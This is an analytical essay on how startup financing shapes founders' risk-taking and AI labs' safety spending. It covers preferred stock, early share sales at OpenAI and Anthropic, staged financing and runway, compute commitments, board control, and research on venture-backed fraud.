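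With preferred stock, even an extremely cautious founder would choose the high-risk strategy, because it pays the founder at least as much whichever way the coins fall. Investors take the first $20 million of any sale, so the founder gets nothing from the $12 million and $20 million sales that make the low-risk strategy safe. The result for common stock is sensitive to the founder's savings, because the square-root rule heavily penalises ending up with exactly nothing. If the founder had just $100,000 in savings, the same calculation would favour high risk with common stock too.

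Preferred stock changes the founder's choice but doesn't make the risk easier to bear. Under the preferred deal, the founder receives an average of $30 million, which is worth as much to the founder as a guaranteed $12.7 million. The difference of about $17.3 million is the founder's cost of bearing risk. If an investor offers a higher price for the shares, the founder keeps more of the company, but the extra stake is worth much less to the founder than its average payoff because it adds to a bet on the same outcome.

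So investors compete in other ways. The model has two kinds of investor, one who monitors the founder and one who is "founder-friendly". The monitor can replace the founder after bad news, which raises the company's value by 10%. But a founder who is replaced loses the benefit of being in charge, which the founder values at $2 million. Overall, the two offers are worth almost the same to the founder, about $14.7 million each.

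The founder-friendly investor then adds an early sale to its offer, agreeing to buy $2 million of the founder's own shares at a fair price if the first news is good. The founder's average payout is still $30 million, but the cost of bearing risk falls by about $2.5 million, which makes this offer clearly better for the founder than the monitor's. The founder gets some cash even if the company later fails, and the diversified fund takes over risk that has little effect on it.

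In this model, "risk" means wide variation in a company's value, which need not involve danger to anyone else. Safe Superintelligence's initial plan to sell nothing before reaching its goal was the kind of all-or-nothing bet that preferred stock rewards, and it allowed for long delays. Other ways of seeking extreme success do reduce safety work. Broughman and Wansley quote the venture investor Reid Hoffman's advice that startups in a hurry might invest less in security and leave problems alone until they threaten the company's survival.

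### What investors offer in return

This bargain is unwritten because a contract cannot easily define how much risk a founder must take, and an investor would not promise in writing to tolerate failure. The founder has to rely on the investor's reputation, which other founders and their lawyers can check before they accept the investor's money.

Founders can rarely sell shares early without their investors' help, because startups usually have the right to buy the shares before an outsider can. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm said in 2021 that half of first and second major funding rounds included some sale of founders' shares. Adam Neumann of the office company WeWork took out about $700 million through share sales and loans before its planned listing collapsed in 2019.

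**Job security.** Founders Fund has announced that it does not remove founders. In data that the economist Michael Ewens gave Broughman and Wansley, about 15% of startups first funded between 2004 and 2014 had replaced their founder with an outside chief executive within four years. A study from the mid-1990s found a figure of 40% within 40 months, though it covered a different set of companies.

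If the company fails, its investors may find the founder a job, back the founder's next startup or arrange an "acqui-hire". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* explains that the buyer in an acqui-hire mainly wants the employees and does not plan to continue the business. The founder can present this outcome as a success even if the investors lose their money.

### Screening, monitoring or persuasion

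The older explanation of preferred stock treats the founder as the person who might waste money or take reckless chances, and the investor as the one who prevents it. Founders know more about their companies than investors do. The economist William Sahlman argued in 1990 that only founders who believed in their companies would agree to let investors be paid first, so the preference screened out weak founders. Investors then used board seats and the threat of withholding the next round to monitor the founders they had chosen.

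Sahlman also saw that the liquidation preference makes a founder's shares behave like an option, which gains value as risk increases. In the older account, investors respond by restraining the founder, while in Broughman and Wansley's they welcome the effect.

Tax may explain part of the pattern without either theory. Laster cites evidence that tax advantages lead US venture investors to use preferred stock, and that investors in countries with different tax rules often use other instruments, including common stock. A change in such rules could be a good test of the two theories. Companies funded with preferred stock should do better on average if it mainly screens founders, while similar founders should produce a wider spread of results, with more failures and more very large successes, if it mainly encourages gambling.

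Early share sales are harder to explain with the older theory. A founder who has cashed out has less reason to work hard, so an investor focused on monitoring should object. But investors competing for popular startups might give founders whatever they ask for. To tell whether investors allow these sales to persuade founders to take risks or to compete for deals, a study would need to compare equally sought-after companies and see whether investors allow larger sales to founders who take bigger risks.

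Participating preferred stock, which gives founders the most consistent push towards risk, has become less common since 2008, a trend that fits the new model poorly. Broughman and Wansley reply that the ordinary preference and the informal promises create most of the incentive to take risks. That is plausible, but their evidence for the promises is mainly individual cases and investors' public statements, and they call for empirical research to separate the possible motives.

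### Share sales at AI laboratories

Early share sales at AI laboratories have spread from founders to ordinary staff. More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and roughly 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026) reports a further sale of about $7 billion in August 2026. Anthropic held a staff share sale in April 2026.

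When Anthropic listed, its roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of their shares in the offering. That is only about 1% of what they owned.

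These share sales look more like a way to keep staff than a reward for taking risks. Fortune (2025) describes them as a retention tool, and the OpenAI sale it covers was open to people who had worked there for at least two years. Most sellers had no say in the company's strategy.

Control over who may sell shares can still affect safety, because it affects who can afford to leave. OpenAI's earlier share sales penalised former employees who had joined competitors, until the company changed its rules in 2024 after criticism, according to Fortune (2024). Under the old rules, a researcher who thought OpenAI was careless could have lost money by moving to a more careful laboratory. Anthropic considered barring shareholders from selling for longer than usual after its listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

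### Deals that hire the founders

Some AI founders have done very well when leaving their startups. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the AI lab Inflection, along with most of its staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Less than a year earlier, Inflection had raised $1.3 billion. That August, Google rehired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion that included a licence to its technology.

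In July 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding startup Windsurf and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Many of the remaining employees reportedly expected to get little from the deal, until another startup bought the rest of the company days later. As in the sale of Trados, the people whose cooperation the buyer needed got better terms than other shareholders.

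The prospect of such a deal makes founders more willing to gamble. Suppose the square-root founder in the $60 million example owns a third of the common stock. If failure leaves the founder with nothing, the gamble is worth taking only if its chance of success is at least 11.5%. If failure brings a job worth $1 million, that threshold falls to 5.6%. The effect on safety depends on what buyers pay for. If they mostly want people who can build powerful models quickly, a founder can get a better deal by working on capability, even while the company is losing money.

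### Whether early wealth makes founders bolder

The same founder would take more risk after selling some stock early. With $10 million in cash and a third of the common stock, the founder would turn down the $60 million offer for a 3.8% chance of the $1 billion one. Broughman and Wansley expect this effect. It follows from the square-root rule, under which people mind a gamble of a given size less as they grow richer, but some other models of risk aversion don't produce it.

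But waiting is a financial risk too, since a competitor may release first. Suppose a founder's only wealth is a $10 million stake, and a delay for safety testing would cut its value by $2 million. By the square-root rule, the loss hurts about 30% less if the founder also has $10 million in cash. Early wealth therefore makes both gambles and delays easier to accept, so a founder's other aims matter more. These may lead the founder to speed up to win the race or slow down to avoid causing a disaster.

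A founder who has been promised an early sale of shares has to show growth to get it, so the pressure to hurry is greatest before the sale. Afterwards, investors have one less incentive to offer. If this is right, early sales should encourage risk most at young laboratories whose founders are not yet rich, and much less at OpenAI or Anthropic.

No one seems to have directly tested whether cashing out changes how founders treat safety. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asks whether newly rich staff will leave, but it is too soon after the listing to tell. Researchers could use OpenAI's two-year rule to compare employees who had just qualified to sell in 2025 with those who had just missed out, and see which group was more likely to resign or to object publicly to a release.

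## Financing in rounds: what milestones and short cash reserves do to safety work

Founders have to show growth to sell some of their shares early, but the more basic reason is that the company may run out of money without it. Investors rarely provide all the money a startup will need upfront. They use staged financing, investing in successive rounds that each depend on progress since the last.

### Why investors pay in stages

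Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of paying $100 million. An investor who funds all of it at once pays $10 million for an average return of $10 million, and so gains nothing. Now suppose the first $2 million pays for an experiment. In 20% of cases it shows that the project has even odds of success, and in the other 80% that the project is hopeless. The investor pays the other $8 million only after a good result:

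Expected gain = 0.2 × (0.5 × $100m − $8m) − $2m = $6.4m

The project still succeeds 10% of the time. The entire gain comes from not spending $8 million in the 80% of cases that would have failed anyway.

An investor can commit in advance to making a later payment if the company meets a stated target, or the two sides can negotiate the payment when the company's money runs low. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) examined 464 funding rounds at 290 German companies, some of which combined the two methods. The choice depended partly on which side was likely to have more bargaining power when the company next needed money. Advance commitments rarely cover more than one later payment, according to *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017), because success is hard to define in advance for a very new technology.

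*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined 794 venture-backed companies and found shorter gaps between funding rounds in industries that spent heavily on research, owned few buildings and machines, and had market values far above the accounting value of their assets. Investors can sell a failed company's factory but recover very little from failed research. Although the data are more than 30 years old, a young AI laboratory that rents its computers has all three characteristics.

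Financing in rounds can help safety. An investor who learns after putting in the first $2 million that a product is dangerous can stop funding it before it reaches any customers. But this only works if the first round pays for tests of danger, and investors usually want it to test whether the product works and will sell.

### Pressure before a milestone

A founder who knows that investors may stop funding the company has a reason to make early results look better than they are. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) calls this window dressing. *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), which uses an earlier version of the model, found that a founder financed with a simple mix of debt and shares will always window-dress.

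Their remedy is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Flattering results make the investor less likely to close the company but more likely to take the shares, which leaves the founder with less of the profit. The model is theoretical, and the remedy may work less well with ordinary preferred stock, which investors usually convert only when the company is sold or listed.

Founders can also mislead investors by not looking for problems. Suppose a founder's stake is worth $10 million if the next round closes and nothing if it doesn't. A test has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, and investors would refuse to fund the company if they learned of it. Running the test costs the founder an expected $2 million. An undetected flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company later, so skipping the test costs the founder only $0.2 million in expectation. If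 the accident would also do $1 billion of harm to outsiders, they lose an expected $20 million.

Skipping a test only helps a founder if investors don't ask about it. Once the test is cheap and standard, investors may assume that a founder without a result is hiding a bad one. Most founders would then be better off running the test.

Safety work can lose out even when nobody is hiding anything. In the model used earlier, owners spend on safety until −h′(s) × L = 1. Suppose the company must first raise another round and an accident could only happen after that. Let q be the chance that it gets the money, and m the value today of one extra dollar in the bank. The condition becomes:

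−h′(s) × q × L = m

Safety work is worth less to owners when q, the chance of raising the round, is low, because a company that fails to raise it has nothing left to lose in an accident. The value to owners of an extra dollar, m, is above 1 if that dollar might keep the company alive or save it from selling shares at a low price. With the same invented accident curve and a $1 billion loss, owners spend $9 million on safety when q and m are both 1. If q is 0.5 and m is 2, they spend $4 million, and the chance of an accident at a company that survives doubles from 1% to 2%.

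Other spending that pays off late, such as long-term research, suffers in the same way. Work that raises q is an exception, because founders value it for bringing in the next round. Making a model follow instructions reliably may raise q, since investors can see the result in a demonstration. Searching for rare but catastrophic behaviour probably won't, and finding it could lower q.

### Runway and the fear of the next round

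A startup with $24 million in the bank that spends $1.5 million a month has a runway of 16 months. Adding a safety team costing $0.2 million a month shortens the runway to about 14. If the founders set aside the last six months for raising money, they have ten months to reach the next milestone without the safety team and about eight with it. A team that accounts for 12% of monthly spending therefore reduces the time available to reach the milestone by almost a fifth.

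The founders could avoid this by raising another $3.2 million at the start. If investors value the company at $96 million before the deal, the founders would sell 22% of it instead of 20%. That is a small difference, but they can raise the extra money only when investors are willing to provide it.

Sometimes investors won't fund a company's next round even though nothing is wrong with the company. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk, and they use a model to show how the fear of it can be self-fulfilling. In one illustrative example, with values taken here as millions of dollars, a company needs $100 million each period. It has a 50% chance of meeting a buyer, a 20% chance of failing and a 30% chance of needing the same amount again. A buyer pays $300 million if the company could raise money elsewhere, but only $100 million if it couldn't. Good and bad markets each have an 80%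 chance of lasting another period, and investors require a 10% return.

With these values, funding the company is expected to gain investors about $23 million in a good market and lose them about $35 million in a bad one. Investors in the bad market are right to refuse, but the buyer's offer is low only because they won't fund the company.

An investor with enough money for two payments faces the same choice when the second comes due, and will also refuse. Without a binding promise, the investor needs enough to keep paying indefinitely. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf calculate that this takes $50 million for a company that needs $5 million a period, assuming a 10% return. With a binding promise, the investor would need less, but founders might keep spending the money after the project had become hopeless. That waste is greatest at the most experimental companies, so investors leave those companies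 the most exposed to losing their funding.

Investors take more chances when money is plentiful. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 US startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. They measured market activity by the number of other startups first funded in the same quarter. The chance of bankruptcy rose from 20% for startups funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to 35% for those funded in a fairly busy one (the 75th). Among companies that later went public, the same difference in activity raised value at listing by about $54 million.

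Promising new technologies could explain both the increase in funding and the wider spread of results. To isolate the effect of funding, the researchers used the money raised one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds often decide how much to put into buyout and venture funds together, so a good period for buyout funds brings startups money for reasons unrelated to their ideas. The effect was larger when the researchers used only the variation in venture funding linked to buyout fundraising.

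A hot venture market may both help and hurt safety. Founders can more easily afford a safety team and a longer runway, but investors also back more companies that are likely to fail, and those companies have less to lose from an accident.

*Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity* (Chen, 2025) provides more recent evidence, from 148,880 US startups between 2000 and 2023. Chen used a language model to rate how strongly news articles implied that a startup would have trouble raising money, then trained smaller models to do the same for about 4 million articles. The main results are for startups that had raised money within the past six quarters. When the estimated chance of trouble raising money rose by 10 percentage points, these startups filed for 8% fewer patents and 9.2% fewer new product trademarks, and their employment growth slowed by 19.9%. The largest cuts were in the most original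 research.

The fear fell sharply in the quarter when a company raised money but was back to its old level within two quarters. Larger and later-stage startups reacted more strongly than small ones.

On average, founders who feared for their funding launched less, hired less and saved their cash, which doesn't fit the idea that they rush products out to impress investors. They may also have cut safety research, since it is expensive and slow to pay off, like original research, but Chen did not measure this. Chen estimated the effect of financing risk from swings in economic uncertainty, assuming that these swings affected startups only through fears about funding. Uncertainty probably also makes customers more cautious, which would make the estimate too large.

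### When the milestone is a safety test

Staged financing can also pay for safety work, as it does in drug development. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give the example of a biotechnology company that tests a compound in mice. Depending on the results, investors may pay for trials in primates, ask for more mouse studies or close the project. In the United States, a company normally needs laboratory and animal evidence of safety before the regulator will let it test a drug in people, and the first human trials mainly test safety and dosage.

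In the staging example, the $2 million experiment could be a toxicity study. The investor would pay for it because it raises the project's expected value from zero to $6.4 million. The founder also has a reason to run it, since a good result raises the company's value and skipping the study leaves nothing to sell.

Three features of drug regulation make this work. An outside regulator decides which tests count, the company cannot sell the drug without passing them, and most of the tests come before the most expensive stage. AI developers more often set their own tests. For example, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic warned in its amended listing documents that its models may "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds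 up progress, and reaching it triggers extra safety rules. But Anthropic wrote the policy and can rewrite it, whereas a drug company that is running out of money cannot change the regulator's rules.

Large customers could have an effect similar to a regulator's. If banks or hospitals refused to buy a model that had not passed an outside test, passing the test would become a sales milestone, and investors would want the company to reach it.

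### Conditional money at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest developers have also taken money with conditions. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, paid in two stages. The total would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished its restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December.

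Half of the money depended on OpenAI changing its legal form, not on a product or a safety result. The deadline gave OpenAI a strong reason to settle quickly with anyone who could block the change, including the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and gave them more leverage to ask for concessions.

SoftBank paid in stages again in 2026, agreeing to invest another $30 billion in three payments of $10 billion in April, July and October, according to the Chinese finance column 投资随笔天地 (*软银100亿美元投资OpenAI*, 2026). By November it was in talks to put only hundreds of millions into OpenAI's next round, according to 24/7 Wall St. (*SoftBank's shrinking OpenAI check signals a shift in AI deal sizing*, 2026), citing the New York Times. OpenAI had by then raised $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted for the round, so it could do without a large cheque from SoftBank. But even a company worth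 more than $1 trillion cannot be certain that its biggest backer will keep investing.

*SoftBank's debt-fuelled AI bet faces its reckoning at earnings* (Stanciuc, 2026) described doubts in August about how SoftBank would pay for tens of billions of dollars in AI commitments while its debts were falling due. SoftBank has a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to its OpenAI shares, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral* (Singh, 2026). If those shares fell, SoftBank might be less able to borrow just when OpenAI most needed its money. That gives OpenAI a reason to avoid both an accident that would frighten investors and a bad quarter.

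In April 2026 Amazon promised Anthropic $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more tied to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment site inter.capital. Google, another of Anthropic's cloud suppliers, reportedly made a similar promise of $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later. If the milestones are based on sales or computing use, delaying a release would postpone the remaining investment as well as the revenue.

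Some milestones apply to the supplier rather than the AI company. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic does not have to hit a target to borrow this money, so the facility creates no direct pressure to release a model early. However, Anthropic can borrow more as it takes on more computing capacity, which it then has to pay for.

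### Computing contracts as fixed costs

A startup that is short of money can usually cut spending within a few months, but a developer with long computing contracts has much less room to do so. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic's fixed commitments to Google and Amazon, plus its contract with Microsoft, total at least $276.2 billion, although Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments of all kinds, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027.

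Anthropic's customers are much less committed. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company has been moving customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Given the mismatch, it says in its listing documents, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

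Developers sign long contracts because short ones cost more. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power it bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

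Few companies would pay for a flexible computing contract just to be able to stop. Suppose a developer can rent computers for $1 billion a month under a long contract, or for $1.3 billion a month with the right to leave on 90 days' notice. If it stops training and selling models for six months over a safety problem, it pays $6 billion under the long contract and $3.9 billion under the flexible one. The flexible contract saves $2.1 billion, but it costs an extra $300 million a month, which cancels the saving after seven months of normal operation. It makes financial sense only for a company that expects to stop very often or has other reasons to want a way out.

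Anthropic has such a contract. It rents computers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. The short notice period helps Anthropic if it wants to slow down, but it also lets SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, take the computers away.

One advantage of fixed contracts for safety is that a developer that has already paid for more computers than its customers need can use the spare ones for safety research at almost no extra cost. When customers want every machine, the same research means turning away revenue. These contracts therefore put the most pressure on computing time for safety when sales are strong, and on salaries and other cash spending when sales are weak.

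### Whether a large reserve removes the pressure

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its listing and still had $131 billion. In the first half of 2026, its operations and investments together brought in more cash than they used. A company in that position doesn't need to impress investors before its next round, and a year's pay for the thousand safety researchers in the earlier example would cost less than 1% of the reserve.

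The reserve looks smaller next to the computing bills. If Anthropic's sales stopped, the $131 billion would cover its commitments at next year's rate for about 22 months, not much longer than the runway of the startup with $24 million. Sales are very unlikely to stop, but they could stop growing. At the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due next year.

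The gap would widen later. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of the commitments fall before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until then, it would total about $288 billion, leaving Anthropic about $163 billion short before staff pay. The $131 billion reserve would not cover that alone. Adding the money from the listing and the $26 billion private share sale would close the gap, but might not leave enough for the company's other costs. However, two more quarters of growth at the third quarter's pace would double revenue and eliminate the shortfall.

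Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model's release by a month or two. The earlier upper estimate put the cost of a one-month delay at almost $2 billion of revenue a quarter, about 1.5% of the reserve. Several years without growth would be harder to afford. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company planned its computing purchases around a low-growth case that it expected to beat about 90% of the time. If it still plans this way, the contracts should threaten the company only in the worst 10% of outcomes, but it has taken on some of its largest commitments since then.

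Smaller laboratories have less protection. The $2 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised in April 2025 could, by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's rule, fund $200 million a year in spending indefinitely if it earned 10%, and less if the money sat in a bank. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. At that rate, $2 billion would last about five weeks. A laboratory that can make progress with far less computing can wait longer before raising money again, but one that tries to match the leaders will soon have to ask investors for more.

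Large cash reserves also don't remove the pressure from competitors. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow its AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. With $131 billion in hand, Anthropic could have paid for a pause of several months by itself, so it is probably reluctant more because it fears falling behind than because it lacks money.

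## Who controls a startup, and whether investor control prevents fraud

Investors can influence a startup by refusing to fund its next round. Between rounds, their power depends on how many board seats they hold, which decisions they can veto and whether they can dismiss the founder.

### Blocking a decision and making one

A startup's board hires and fires the chief executive, approves large budget items, and decides whether to issue shares, sell the company or close it. Shareholders elect the directors, though financing contracts usually specify who fills each seat. Investors also negotiate vetoes over specific decisions, such as a sale. Ewens and Malenko (2025) point out in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* that vetoes and shareholder votes let investors block a transaction but not start one, which makes board seats especially important.

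Suppose a board has two founders, two investors and one independent director, who works for neither side. If the investors want an outside auditor and the founders don't, the independent director casts the deciding vote. If the founders held three of the five seats, they could refuse, and the investors couldn't force an audit even if they had the power to veto a sale of the company. The investors could threaten to withhold funding in the next round, but only if the company needed another round.

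Control can also change hands as a company does well or badly. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examined 213 venture investments and found that many of the contracts tied control to measures of performance. Investors took full control if the company did poorly. If it did very well, they kept their share of the profits but gave up most of their control. Under such contracts, investors have the least say over the companies that grow large enough to do the most harm. A contract could also give investors control if a product failed a safety test, but someone would have to ask for that clause during negotiations.

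Dismissing the founder is the most drastic of these powers. Startups that replace their founders do worse on average than those that keep them, but investors are more likely to replace the founder of a company already in trouble. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, tried to isolate the effect of replacement by using changes in state non-compete laws that made it easier or harder for startups to hire outside executives. They estimated that replacing the founder improved performance. They measured commercial success, not whether the new executives were more careful about harm to other people.

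None of these powers helps directors who don't know what is happening at the company. Axios' *AllHere founder arrest shows it's easy for startups to scam VCs* (2024) reports that investors in young startups rely almost exclusively on management for financial data. Christine Hunsicker, who founded the clothing company CaaStle, admitted in March 2026 to giving investors false financial statements for more than six years (The Race to the Bottom, *Fashion Fraud*).

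### How founders gained control of boards

Ewens and Malenko combined regulatory filings with a commercial database to reconstruct the boards of 7,780 startups between 2002 and 2017. The average board had 4.5 members, of whom about two were investors, 1.7 were executives and 0.8 were independent. Executives, usually the founders at that stage, controlled 47% of boards at the first financing. Investors controlled 62% of boards by the fourth. In between, many companies had a board on which neither side had a majority and an independent director could break ties.

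These independent directors seem to be there partly to settle disputes. A company was 19% more likely to have an independent director with a tie-breaking vote if its first round included an investor with a record of replacing chief executives.

Founders have come to keep control of their startups for longer. Among startups first financed in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round. Among those first financed in 2013, investors controlled about 25%, and founder control had almost doubled.

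One reason is that many startups came to need less money. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, so some kinds of startup no longer had to buy their own machines. Investor control then became less common in the industries that benefited most, relative to other industries. Founders also controlled more boards in regions where venture funds had more unspent money, which suggests they used competition among investors to get better terms.

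AI laboratories need far more money than a typical software startup did in 2013, which should strengthen investors' bargaining position. But investors have competed hard to fund the best-known laboratories, and that helps founders. The data end before the AI boom, so they can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

### Counting alleged frauds

A founder who controls the board has more freedom to mislead investors. To see whether such founders do so more often, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, collected lawsuits and media reports accusing US venture-backed startups or their founders of deceiving people about something important. The detailed figures below come from the February 2026 version, which covers 614 cases at companies founded since 2000. A later revision covers 654 cases and reaches the same main conclusions.

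One case is Frank, a student finance startup that JPMorgan agreed to buy for $175 million. Its founder, Charlie Javice, told the bank that Frank had about 4.25 million users, when it had closer to 300,000. Javice was sentenced to more than seven years in prison.

Most of the cases are less clear than that. The researchers class 512 of the 614 as enforced, meaning that a regulator or prosecutor acted or that a private lawsuit was not withdrawn or dismissed. Many of these ended in settlements, in which companies rarely admit wrongdoing. The other 102 are dismissed lawsuits and accusations in the news. The researchers include dismissed lawsuits because judges often reject a case without deciding whether the accusation is true. For example, a judge dismissed investors' claims against the head of Spartan Micro because their contracts required arbitration.

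Among startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had a detected fraud case. The share alleged to have committed fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Stricter enforcement probably doesn't explain the rise, because over the same period the rate fell among companies owned by private equity funds and was flat or falling among public companies.

### Newly listed companies as a test

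Any count like this misses undetected fraud. A private company can deceive its investors for years without being sued, and venture-backed companies attract more attention than other private companies. Dyck and colleagues therefore compared companies that had just gone public, which all face the same disclosure rules and close attention from lawyers. The researchers counted class actions, in which shareholders sue as a group, if the alleged deception began within two years of the IPO.

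Among companies that listed between 2002 and 2023, 8.6% of those with venture backing faced such a lawsuit, compared with 3.4% of the others. Among the 1,707 companies with enough data to adjust for industry, year of listing, size and revenue growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, or 54% of the group's average lawsuit rate.

The researchers link the gap to the spread of founder-friendly terms because the gap is statistically significant for companies that listed in 2013–2023 but not for those that listed in 2002–2012. This is weak evidence because, with the same adjustments, the estimated gap was 4.3 points in the later period and 4.5 in the earlier one. The earlier estimate is less certain mainly because it comes from 501 companies instead of 1,206.

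Shareholders also tend to sue after a sharp fall in the share price. If venture-backed companies have more volatile share prices than others of the same size and growth, they would face more lawsuits even with equally honest managers.

### Founder-controlled boards

The study followed 78,852 venture-backed startups year by year to see what predicted the start of an alleged fraud. On average, alleged frauds began at 6.7 of every 10,000 startups each year. Startups with founder-controlled boards had 5.9 more per 10,000 each year than startups with other boards, after adjusting for factors such as industry, valuation and money raised. Dividing 5.9 by 6.7 gives the widely quoted figure that startups with founder-controlled boards are 88% more likely to commit fraud.

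The estimate gets smaller when the researchers leave out some types of case:

| Cases included | Average new frauds per 10,000 startups a year | Extra with a founder-controlled board | Extra as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7 | 5.9 | 88% |
| Enforced cases only | 5.7 | 4.0 | 70% |
| All except class actions | 5.1 | 2.4 | 47% |

The result is only marginally significant when class actions are excluded. Class actions also fit the method poorly, because the researchers did not know when the deception in those cases started and used the year of the IPO instead. For those cases, the model may partly be predicting which startups go public.

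Startups with more investors also had more alleged fraud. One additional investor raised the risk by 8.4% of the average risk. So did a 10-point increase in the share of investors who were not independent venture firms, such as mutual funds, hedge funds and wealthy individuals. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, the researchers write that when all investors share the job of monitoring, none of them takes responsibility for it.

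Suppose a fraud would wipe out a $50 million investment in a startup, and a $1 million audit would lower the chance of that fraud by 5 percentage points. A single investor would save an expected $2.5 million and so would pay for the audit. If ten investors had put in $5 million each, each would save only $250,000, and none would pay for the audit alone.

Startups that first raise venture money in hot markets also seem more likely to face a fraud case later. The researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in valuations in a startup's industry at the time of that first raise increased this chance by 27% of the average. When they isolated the effect of plentiful capital using money raised by buyout funds, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did in their study of startup failures, the estimate rose to 139%. The direction is plausible, since investors competing for deals check less and concede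 more. But such a large jump may mean that buyout money also flows into industries that differ in other ways.

The study finds that control, ownership and investor terms explain 5.6 times as much of the variation in fraud as founders' age, education, gender and experience do, but still only about 0.016% of it. Fraud is so rare that an investor couldn't use these factors to identify the dishonest companies.

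### Whether founder control is the cause

Founder control of boards is not random, because the most sought-after founders can demand it. Those founders are also under the most pressure to live up to a high valuation. Dyck and colleagues adjust for valuation and describe their results as correlations. They lack board data for 72% of the yearly observations, and they count any executive-controlled board as founder-controlled, even if some of the executives are hired managers.

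Another possibility is that investors who control a board can dismiss a deceitful founder and keep the matter out of court, while investors without control may have to sue. Founder-controlled companies would then look worse in lawsuit data even if deceit were equally common everywhere. But if this were the main explanation, the link should be strongest in cases from before a company went public. The estimate in the table falls when class actions are left out, which suggests the opposite.

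Founder control also predicts lawsuits by public shareholders, who cannot settle disputes privately in the boardroom. Among venture-backed companies that went public, those with a founder-controlled board in the year before the IPO had a higher risk of facing a class action, and the increase equaled 42% of the average risk. For companies that listed with two classes of shares, which usually give founders extra votes, the increase equaled 80% of the average.

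The researchers also compared each company with itself in different years. This removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as a founder's character, but it introduces a bias. Because a company leaves the data in the year its fraud begins, anything that grows as a company ages, such as its number of investors, tends to look like a warning sign. Founder control usually declines with age, so the bias should make it look safer than it is. Yet the estimate for founder-controlled boards rose from 5.9 to 7.8 per 10,000.

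Investor control therefore probably prevents some fraud, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The risk of fraud was much lower at startups where investors controlled the board outright than at those where control was shared, so adding one independent director may not reduce it as much as full investor control would.

### Who pays when a fraud comes to light

Founders accused of fraud seem to have little trouble raising money again. Dyck and colleagues matched each one with a similar founder who had never been accused, and counted the venture-backed startups that each founded over the next six years. The accused founders started slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the venture market does not discipline fraudulent founders.

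That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers matched founders on age, education, experience and industry, but not on how much money their companies had raised. The median company in the fraud cases had raised $47 million by the time the alleged fraud came to light, while the average in the wider sample was $3.6 million. A founder who has raised $47 million would normally find it easier than most to raise money again, so the comparison could hide a real penalty. The accused group also includes people whose cases were dismissed or who ran successful public companies that settled a class action.

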